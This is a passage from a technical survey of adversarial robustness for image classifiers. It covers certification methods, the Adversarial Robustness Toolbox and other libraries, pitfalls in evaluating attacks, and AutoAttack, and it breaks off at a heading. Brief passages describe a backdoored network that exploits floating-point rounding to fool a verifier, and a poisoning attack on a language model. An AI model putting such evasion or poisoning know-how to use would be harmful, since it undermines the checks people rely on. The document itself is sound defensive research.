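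The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. Ordinary training does not include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. More recent versions pass the noisy image through a diffusion model, which removes most of the noise before classification.

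### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most frequent label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p from the count, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, output the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

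Step 2 needs new copies because the winning label's lead in a small sample may be partly due to chance. For a lower bound of 0.9, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies must receive that label. One certificate takes 100,100 predictions, and the method has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust.

More samples help less and less. This table gives the radius for σ = 0.5 at 99.9% confidence:

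| Samples in step 2 | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 2.17 |

If the true probability is 0.9, the certified radius can't exceed 0.64, however many samples are used. If f never makes a mistake, the true radius is infinite, but the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples is 1.91.

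Certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images. Predicting an ImageNet label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image. The classifier abstains if the top label's lead could be due to chance, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the classifier abstain often by using a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which may leave the top label with barely more than half of the votes.

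The developer also has to choose σ. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but certified accuracy was still 12% at a radius of 3. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each input. The proof holds only if σ is constant within the certified radius, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy by a relative 16% to 20% over earlier input-dependent methods at radii of 0.5 to 1. It required about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

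### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces sampling with arithmetic. It starts from the range that each input value can take under an ℓ∞ limit and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output. For a layer with weights W and bias b, the centre μ and radius r of the ranges change as follows:

μ → Wμ + b  and  r → |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of each range.

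Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

At x = (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.3, so the label is positive. These are the ranges for two ℓ∞ limits:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Score | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

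At ε = 0.05, interval bounds show that the score can't fall below 0.1, which certifies the input. At ε = 0.1, the computed range includes negative scores, so the method can't certify the input even though it is robust. Both neurons stay active, so the score equals 2x₂ − 0.5 and never falls below 0.1. The score doesn't depend on x₁, but the interval calculation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which would require x₁ to be 0.5 and 0.7 at once. Interval bounds certify this input up to ε = 0.075, half the true distance of 0.15 to the decision boundary.

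Interval bounds can lose more of these cancellations at every layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares the exact radius of the output range with the radius from interval bounds. For linear layers, the exact calculation multiplies the weight matrices before taking absolute values, while the interval calculation takes absolute values first. In randomly initialised linear networks, the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius falls exponentially with depth. If each of ten layers halved this ratio, the interval would be about 1,000 times too wide.

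Gowal and colleagues made the method useful by training networks whose intervals stay narrow. They compute the worst logits that the bounds allow, the lowest for the true label and the highest for the others, and add the cross-entropy of these logits to the ordinary loss. Computing the bounds takes about as long as two forward passes. They start training with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, because wide intervals make the early steps unstable.

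Keeping intervals narrow restricts what a network can learn. Mao and colleagues show that for two linear layers of width d, the bounds are exact only if the weights combine with almost no cancellation. If none of the combined weights is zero, only 2d − 1 of their d² signs can be chosen freely, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100. This helps explain why certified networks have low clean accuracy.

### DeepZ and the toolbox's methods

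The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists three certification modules: randomized smoothing, interval and DeepZ. DeepZ keeps some of the relationships that intervals lose. It uses zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as lists of linear expressions with shared variables. In the example at ε = 0.1, the inputs are

x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1e₁  and  x₂ = 0.4 + 0.1e₂

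with e₁ and e₂ anywhere between −1 and 1. Then h₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ and h₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂. In the score, e₁ cancels and leaves 0.3 + 0.2e₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so DeepZ certifies the input that intervals could not.

The result is exact only because neither neuron can become negative. If a neuron's value a before the ReLU could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the output would no longer be a linear expression. The output would still always lie between 0.5a and 0.5a + 0.5, so the verifier can replace it with 0.5a + 0.25 + 0.25e₃, where e₃ is a new variable. Each such replacement allows some outputs that the neuron can't produce, so DeepZ is incomplete too.

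In one MNIST test in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), DeepPoly, a related method, took 8.08 times as long as DeepZ and 9.54 times as long as intervals, so DeepZ took about 18% longer than intervals. If the bounds from DeepZ are inconclusive, a verifier can pass them to an exact solver, as the RefineZono system does.

### The CLEVER score

A Lipschitz constant can also provide a certificate. It is a number K such that the score never changes by more than K times the length of the perturbation, so an input with score g is robust to perturbations of length up to g/K. For the linear classifier, K is 3, which gives 1.4/3 = 0.47 again. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but for an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to be useful.

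CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the Lipschitz constant near an input instead of bounding it. It computes gradients at many random points around the input and uses their sizes to estimate how fast the score can change there. The resulting radius is not certified, because the random points may miss a place where the score changes faster.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gives a counterexample. Adding a rounding step in front of an undefended network makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, as reduced bit depth does, but leaves the network vulnerable. CLEVER therefore wrongly rates it as extremely robust. Because CLEVER is meant only for functions with a Lipschitz constant, and a function that jumps has none, Goodfellow replaces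 the jumps with ramps so steep and narrow that CLEVER's random sample points are almost certain to miss them.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER works on logits, which avoids saturated outputs, and that sampling many points makes it likely to escape a small region of useless gradients. It accepts that layers without a derivative remain a concern. Using logits and many samples makes accidental errors less likely, but the score is still not a guarantee. A high score therefore needs the same scrutiny as a failed attack, though a low score is a useful warning.

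### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table gives recent results for networks with deterministic certificates. The ℓ∞ figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), which combines interval bounds with adversarial training. The ℓ2 figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which builds networks from orthogonal matrices. These matrices preserve lengths, so every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

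| Dataset, norm and radius | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
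| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

For CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, SortNet, which uses a special architecture, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%. Its accuracy under attack is less than one point higher, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But that accuracy is low compared with the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which has 73.71% accuracy under attack. Progress has also been slow, as Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.04% in 2018.

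Certified defences trail adversarial training partly because verifiers cannot prove all the robustness a network may have. Melis and colleagues tried to certify the adversarially trained teacher for their 8/255 model. It had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and the network may well be robust on many others. The rest of the gap is a real loss of accuracy, since the certified network classified only 53.69% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) found a similar trade-off for ℓ2 perturbations. One training setup gave 91.5% clean accuracy but no certificates at 36/255, and another gave 74% clean accuracy and 64.3% certified accuracy.

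On ImageNet, smoothing still does better at large radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the 2026 network, although their guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. A newer smoothing method, in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), reaches 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, presumably also in ℓ2.

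### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction won't change under perturbations up to a given radius in a given norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but only 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. These results are compatible because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius. None of these certificates covers cropping or blurring.

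The same conversion limits smoothing in ℓ∞. A change of ε in each of d values has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius R guarantees only R/√d in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4/255, less than half a brightness step, on an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white, even if every noisy copy got the same label. A better conversion is impossible without knowing more about f, because f could be the worst-case linear classifier, whose nearest boundary lies in the direction that changes every value by the same amount.

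Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. For example, averaging 4-by-4 blocks of pixels divides the noise by four, so an image with four times the width and height could take four times the σ. But √d also grows by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. Interval bounds avoid this problem because they work directly in ℓ∞, but Melis and colleagues' results come from networks with only seven layers.

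A proof about a network's formula may also not hold for the program that runs the network, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested verifiers on a network with a hidden backdoor that exploited 32-bit arithmetic. DeepZ, which ran in 64-bit arithmetic, wrongly reported 94% robust accuracy, the same as for the unaltered network, but it detected the backdoors in two other networks and certified no inputs for them.

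## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and other libraries

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library started by IBM, includes many of the attacks and defences described so far. Evaluators can use it to run FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, ZOO, Square Attack, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. It also includes most of the input transformations that Athalye and colleagues broke. Its documentation doesn't list DDN, σ-zero or RayS, so evaluators need other code for those.

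### One interface for every model

PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn run models differently, so attack code for one doesn't work with the others. The toolbox solves this with a wrapper, an object that contains the model and gives every attack the same functions to call. In the design described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, every wrapper has a `predict` function that returns the model's outputs. Wrappers for neural networks also have `loss_gradient`, which returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

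To run an attack, the user creates it with a wrapped model and passes images to the attack's `generate` function, which returns altered images. PGD calls `loss_gradient` at every step, while HopSkipJump needs only `predict`. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, users can combine white-box attacks with wrappers that provide loss gradients.

The wrapper also stores the valid range of the inputs and any normalisation the model needs, which often means subtracting a mean from every pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. If the wrapper does this, ε refers to pixel values as usual, but if the evaluator normalises the images before attacking them, ε refers to the normalised values. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a limit of 8/255 then allows pixel changes of only 2/255, so the model looks more robust than it is.

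Attacks can change when developers rewrite them for a common interface. Carlini and Wagner minimised their objective with the Adam optimiser, but version 1.0.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox used gradient descent with a line search. In the toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, the default ensemble for AutoAttack consists of PGD, two versions of APGD, DeepFool and Square Attack. Croce and Hein's original ensemble has the minimum-norm attack FAB in place of PGD and DeepFool. The toolbox's default perturbation limit for AutoAttack is 0.3, which suits MNIST but is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy "under AutoAttack" is therefore hard to interpret without the settings.

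### Five kinds of defence

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor | Changes the input before classification | JPEG compression |
| Postprocessor | Changes the scores before returning them | Rounding |
| Trainer | Trains the model by a different procedure | TRADES |
| Transformer | Turns a trained model into a new one | Defensive distillation |
| Detector | Flags suspicious inputs | Subset scanning, which looks for groups of unusual activations |

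A transformer in this sense has nothing to do with the network architecture of the same name.

Preprocessors and postprocessors attach to the wrapper and run whenever an attack calls `predict`. The rounding module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox rounds to three decimals by default, which made ZOO's gradient estimate zero in the linear example.

Trainers and transformers change the parameters and produce an ordinary wrapped model. A detector runs alongside the model without changing its predictions, so PGD on the wrapped model alone simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. An informed attacker has to fool both at once, as Carlini and Wagner did with their extra label. Version 1.0.0 of the toolbox had a `detector_classifier` module for combining the two, but the current documentation doesn't list it among the classifiers.

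### When a defence is active

Each preprocessor has two settings. `apply_fit` switches it on during training, and `apply_predict` switches it on during prediction. These are the defaults in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor*:

| Defences | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix, Cutout, Mixup, label smoothing, Gaussian noise | On | Off |
| Feature squeezing, spatial smoothing, total variance minimisation, PixelDefend, audio and video compression | Off | On |
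| JPEG compression, thermometer encoding | On | On |
| InverseGAN | Off | Off |

The first group of defences changes the training data or labels, for example by blending two images and their labels, so adding one to a trained model has no effect until the developer retrains it. The second group works on a model that is already trained. Thermometer encoding must be applied during both training and prediction because it changes the shape of the input, and a network trained on ordinary images can't process the encoded ones.

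If a defence is off when the evaluator believes it is on, it will look useless because the attack runs against the undefended model. InverseGAN, a relative of Defense-GAN, does nothing until the user switches it on. Feature squeezing is on during prediction, but its default bit depth is 8. Ordinary images already have 8 bits, so the defence leaves them unchanged and only rounds the attacker's altered values to the nearest of 256 levels. To test the 3-bit version, the evaluator has to change the default.

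### How gradients pass through a preprocessor

FGSM and PGD cannot use the true gradient of a step such as rounding, so by default the toolbox uses BPDA with the simplest stand-in, the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This default works well for rounding and light compression because their output closely resembles their input.

Thermometer encoding needs a different approximation because its output is a row of zeros and ones. For each threshold, the toolbox replaces the 0 or 1 with how far the pixel exceeds that threshold, or with zero if it falls short. A pixel at 0.66 gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06 for the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, and zero for the rest. Each of the first six values rises at the same rate as the pixel, so the attacker gets a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the same approximation.

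The default can also make an attack move the input in the wrong direction. Suppose a preprocessor inverts the brightness of each value, so that x becomes 1 − x, and the classifier behind it has weights (−2, 1, −2) and bias 2. The combined model gives the same score as the linear classifier from the earlier examples, 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1. At (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) the score is 1.4, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.28 reaches the boundary. But the identity stand-in does not account for the inversion, so every sign in the gradient is wrong. At ε = 0.3, FGSM moves the input to (1.0, 0.1, 0.8), after clipping, and raises the score to 2.5. PGD uses the same wrong signs at every step. An evaluator would record the input as robust, even though (0.6, 0.7, 0.2) is an adversarial example.

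Shifting, rotating or strongly blurring an image is a more plausible defence than inversion and causes a milder version of the same problem. The evaluator can fix this by overriding `estimate_gradient`.

Evaluating total variance minimisation, which drops pixels at random, also requires averaging gradients over several random draws. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists tools for averaging over crops, rotations, noise, blur and changes in brightness or contrast, but none for randomly dropped pixels, so an evaluator would have to write one.

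The same defence can give different gradients depending on how the developer implements it. If 3-bit rounding is part of the PyTorch network instead of a preprocessor, PyTorch computes the true gradient, which is zero. Spatial smoothing comes in a general version and in versions for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The general version approximates the gradient with the identity, while the others presumably use the exact gradient computed by the framework, so PGD may get different results depending on the version.

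### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether 3-bit feature squeezing protects a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. With the toolbox, the evaluation has six steps:

1. Wrap the network, specifying its loss, number of labels, valid input range and normalisation.
2. Call `predict` on the test images and compute clean accuracy.
3. Run PGD on the wrapped network, for example with 100 steps and five random starts, and compute robust accuracy.
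4. Write a function that returns only the predicted label, put it in a prediction-only wrapper and run HopSkipJump for ℓ∞.
5. Attach the squeezer to both wrappers, with a bit depth of 3, and measure clean accuracy again.
6. Run both attacks again on the defended network.

An untargeted attack needs a label to move away from. The toolbox paper advises against supplying the true labels because of "label leaking", in which the perturbation can reveal the correct label. Without them, the attack moves away from the model's own prediction. If that prediction is wrong, a successful attack can make it right, and with only two labels it always does. Suppose such a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong and an attack flips every prediction. The 950 correct predictions become wrong and the 50 wrong ones become correct, so the evaluator measures 5% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero. The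 evaluator can avoid this error by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

The prediction-only wrapper in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox accepts either a prediction function or a table of recorded inputs and predictions. HopSkipJump needs the function because it queries the classifier on new images. It searches for the smallest perturbation, so the evaluator has to compare the size of each perturbation with 8/255 before counting it as a success. By the earlier estimate, 16 rounds take about 5,000 queries per image, or 5 million for 1,000 images. PGD with these settings takes 500 gradients per image. Running both attacks on the same 200 images would be a reasonable compromise.

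If the function in the prediction-only wrapper already calls the defended network, attaching the squeezer to the wrapper as well applies it twice. The second application has no effect when the defence rounds to the same levels, but it changes the image again when the defence is compression.

In step 6, the evaluator should compute new adversarial examples against the defended network. Reusing those from step 3 tests the defence only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. The old examples are still worth running through the defended network, which takes almost no time. If they fool it more often than the new ones do, the new PGD attack is probably getting bad gradients.

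Suppose PGD lowers accuracy to 0% on the undefended network but only to 60% on the defended one, while HopSkipJump lowers it to 5% and 8%. On the defended network, an attack without gradients has lowered accuracy further than a white-box attack, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The defended network's robust accuracy is at most 8%, and the gradient through the squeezer should be checked. Even if both attacks had left accuracy at 60%, that would not prove robustness, because rounding can also erase the tiny steps HopSkipJump uses to test the area around the boundary.

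The toolbox automates part of this check. Version 1.5.0 added a tool that plots a security curve with PGD and checks for possible gradient masking, another name for gradient obfuscation, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0*. Because PGD uses gradients, the tool doesn't replace a gradient-free attack.

### Contents, releases and governance

LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's organisation for AI projects, says the toolbox was released as open source at the RSA security conference in 2018. Version 1.0 followed in 2019. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, that version extended the library from deep learning and images to conventional models and tabular data. Version 1.2.0 introduced the interfaces for trainers, transformers and postprocessors, three of the five kinds of defence (NewReleases, *ART 1.2.0*).

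IBM moved the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to LF AI in July 2020. The project's site includes a mailing list for technical governance, and IBM Research says its own team leads development. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded some of the work, according to the project's PyPI page.

The project site advertises 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, but the documentation lists more. It has 56 entries for evasion attacks alone, or 47 if versions of the same attack for different frameworks count once. Counted the same way, it lists 29 defences even without detectors: 16 preprocessors, 9 trainers, 3 postprocessors and defensive distillation.

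The documentation is also out of date in places. It still lists support for TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, but NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* reports that version 1.20.0 removed both frameworks and the tools specific to them. That version may also have removed Defense-GAN and InverseGAN, since InverseGAN's documented interface requires a TensorFlow 1 session. It added support for recent YOLO object detectors and a robustness score based on generative models.

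The toolbox's latest version, 1.20.1, dates from July 2025, according to the security-tools website AppSec Santa. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed it as the newest of 67 releases in June 2026 and gives an average of about five weeks between releases, so development seems to have slowed. Release Alert also lists a critical vulnerability in versions up to 1.20.1. A component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning workflows, loads model files without blocking arbitrary Python objects, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the evaluator's computer. Evaluators who test other people's models can reduce this risk by avoiding that component or loading only files they trust.

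### Other libraries

Most other libraries cover fewer types of model or fewer defences:

| Library | Frameworks | Evasion attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | Mostly white-box, plus HopSkipJump | Adversarial training, in tutorials |
| Foolbox | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | White-box and decision-based | None |
| Torchattacks | PyTorch | Mostly white-box, plus Square Attack | None |
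| AdvLib | PyTorch | White-box, many of them minimum-norm | None |
| DeepRobust | PyTorch | Attacks on image and graph classifiers | Adversarial training and defences for graphs |
| SecML | scikit-learn, PyTorch | White-box, plus attacks from other libraries | Classifiers that can reject an input |

CleverHans is the oldest of the six, and its version 4.0 dates from 2021. Foolbox comes from the team that developed the Boundary Attack, and it includes DDN. AdvLib's main developer is Rony, who was first author on the DDN paper. Someone who is evaluating a PyTorch network and doesn't need defences may find one of these smaller libraries simpler than the toolbox. The toolbox is the more obvious choice for a random forest or an XGBoost model.

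*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) surveys 11 libraries for security, privacy and fairness, including CleverHans and the toolbox. It describes the toolbox as the most comprehensive for security, but only partly extensible because its contributor guide is minimal. None of the libraries let users test how a defence against one risk affects other risks.

Their library, Amulet, is designed for such tests. It covers eight risks, including evasion, poisoning, model extraction and discrimination. For evasion, it includes only the PGD attack and adversarial training, so it can't replace the libraries in the table.

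### What Amulet's experiments found

Waheed and colleagues first checked their PGD attack on undefended networks. The attack reduced accuracy to 3.8% on CIFAR-10, close to published results, but only to between 8.6% and 10.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They suspect that CelebA's larger training set makes the networks more robust.

The label problem described above offers a simpler explanation. The CelebA task has two labels, and for three of the four networks, accuracy under attack almost equals the share of images that the network got wrong before the attack:

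| Network | Wrong before the attack | Right under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 8.79% | 10.08% |
| VGG13 | 8.54% | 8.60% |
| VGG16 | 8.62% | 8.65% |
| VGG19 | 8.59% | 8.67% |

An attack that flipped every prediction would produce this pattern. The same pattern appears in LFW, another set of face photographs, where 17.16% of predictions were wrong before the attack and 17.15% were right under the strongest attack. If this explanation is correct, the undefended networks have almost no robust accuracy.

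The library is mainly for measuring the side effects of defences. One experiment examined whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer sensitive attributes such as race or sex from a model's outputs. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On LFW it rose by up to 6 points for race but fell slightly for sex, and the race results varied widely between runs. Waheed and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

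Another experiment tested model extraction, measuring how often a stolen copy gives the same answer as the original. On all four datasets, agreement was higher with a perturbation limit of 0.1 during training than with 0.01, and the researchers suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal. However, that experiment doesn't include copies of undefended models. A separate experiment in the same paper does:

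| Dataset | Undefended | Trained at ε = 0.01 | Trained at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.8% |

The comparison is rough because the undefended models come from different training runs. Still, copies agreed with the undefended models more often than with those trained at 0.01 on all four datasets, and more often than with those trained at 0.1 on census data. The 99.7% on LFW comes from a model with only 66% clean accuracy, which may be trivial to copy because it gives nearly the same answer to every image. These results don't establish that adversarial training helps model thieves.

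Differentially private training, which protects the privacy of training data, had the useful side effect of weakening a poisoning attack on a three-billion-parameter language model. When 67 of 67,349 training examples were poisoned, it reduced the attack's success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 3,367 poisoned examples, the attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time, so testing only one of these amounts would have been misleading about how well the defence works.

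### Should a library include broken defences?

Broken defences are worth keeping in a library for several reasons. Students can add JPEG compression to a network, watch a naive attack fail, then repair the gradient and watch the attack succeed. Researchers proposing a new defence can compare it with old ones without reimplementing them. This saves effort because published defence code is often hard to run, as Carlini and colleagues found.

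Broken defences are also useful for testing attack code. If an updated attack fails against a defence that it used to reduce to 0% accuracy, the developers know they have introduced a bug. An undefended network is a less sensitive test, because even a faulty attack often succeeds against it.

The main objection to keeping broken defences in the toolbox is that users may take inclusion as endorsement. The toolbox paper is written for developers who deploy secure applications as well as for researchers, and the project site presents the number of defence modules as a feature. Waheed and colleagues also count broad coverage as a merit, which gives maintainers a reason to keep old defences. HEART is an extension of the toolbox, and its guide *How to Create Defenses* imports total variance minimisation, JPEG compression and defensive distillation, all of which attackers have broken. The guide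 also imports the attacks PGD and HopSkipJump, so readers can at least test the defences they build.

The toolbox's warnings to users are inconsistent. Most preprocessor entries include a reminder to "keep in mind the limitations of defences" and a link to research on attacks or evaluation. The entries for JPEG compression, PixelDefend, thermometer encoding and total variance minimisation link to the paper by Athalye and colleagues. Those for CutMix, Cutout and Mixup link to a paper on bypassing feature squeezing, a different kind of defence. The entries for Defense-GAN, InverseGAN, Gaussian noise and the audio and video defences have no warning, although Athalye and colleagues also attacked Defense-GAN in their paper.

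Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, but its description in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.evasion* has no warning either, and says the defence produces "a robuster classifier".

Removing these defences would make the library less useful for teaching and testing, so better warnings seem preferable. A link is easy to skip, and "limitations" could mean a small loss of accuracy. The entry for thermometer encoding could instead give the result, 0% accuracy under attack.

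## Whether library attacks find the weaknesses

A failed attack may show only that the attack was weak. Researchers have responded by standardising attacks, so that nobody can choose weak ones or tune them badly, and by testing the libraries' attack code.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* could overestimate robustness. They blamed the need to retune attacks for every new defence, so their AutoAttack leaves the evaluator nothing to tune. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

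| Attack | Approach | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss on the true label | 100 steps, one start |
| APGD with a targeted DLR loss | Pushes the image towards one wrong label at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a given wrong label | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, using only the scores | 5,000 queries |

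An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which means it is still classified correctly after 1,000 steps of APGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 random changes. The targeted attacks try nine wrong labels, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

The targeted loss for a wrong label t is

−(zₖ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

where k is the true label and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The denominator differs from the one in the untargeted DLR loss for a good reason. Suppose the logits are 8, 5, 2 and 0, the first label is correct and the attacker wants the third. With the old denominator, the loss would be −(8 − 2)/(8 − 2) = −1, and it would stay at −1 for any other logits in the same order, so the attacker would have no gradient to follow. With the new one, it is −6/7, or −0.86, and it rises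 as the third logit catches up with the first. The formula needs at least four labels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. Researchers still use AutoAttack widely. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which runs it on 1,024 images per model, attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks.

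AutoAttack can miss weaknesses. For example, it greatly overestimated the robustness of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench excludes

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test and restricts which defences may enter. An eligible model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, make deterministic predictions, and classify inputs without running an optimisation loop. According to RobustBench, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much, except for those with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing.

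Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke would fail at least one rule. For example, 3-bit rounding breaks the rule on gradients, random resizing and padding breaks the rule on randomness, and Defense-GAN breaks the rule on optimisation loops. The rules therefore exclude many of the defences that AutoAttack is most likely to overrate. This makes AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard weak evidence of how it would do on the excluded defences, several of which are in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

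Developers can also tune a defence until it passes a fixed test. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack warns that its result may be too high. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard gives two figures for each defence, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. The second figure is the better estimate of robustness.

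### An early warning about reimplemented attacks

DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, ran 16 attacks against 13 defended models and computed 12 metrics. In a critique published the same year, Nicholas Carlini objected that DeepSec attacked the defences with adversarial examples computed on undefended models and averaged its results over attacks. He also argued that faulty reimplementations made attacks and defences look much less effective than they were.

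Averaging accuracy across attacks can hide a complete failure. If one attack lowers accuracy to 0% and nine others leave it at 90%, the average is 81%, but an attacker would use the first one. AutoAttack avoids this problem by taking the worst result for each image. Cinà and colleagues add that DeepSec tested only one perturbation limit and had no metric for ranking the attacks.

### How AttackBench tests an attack

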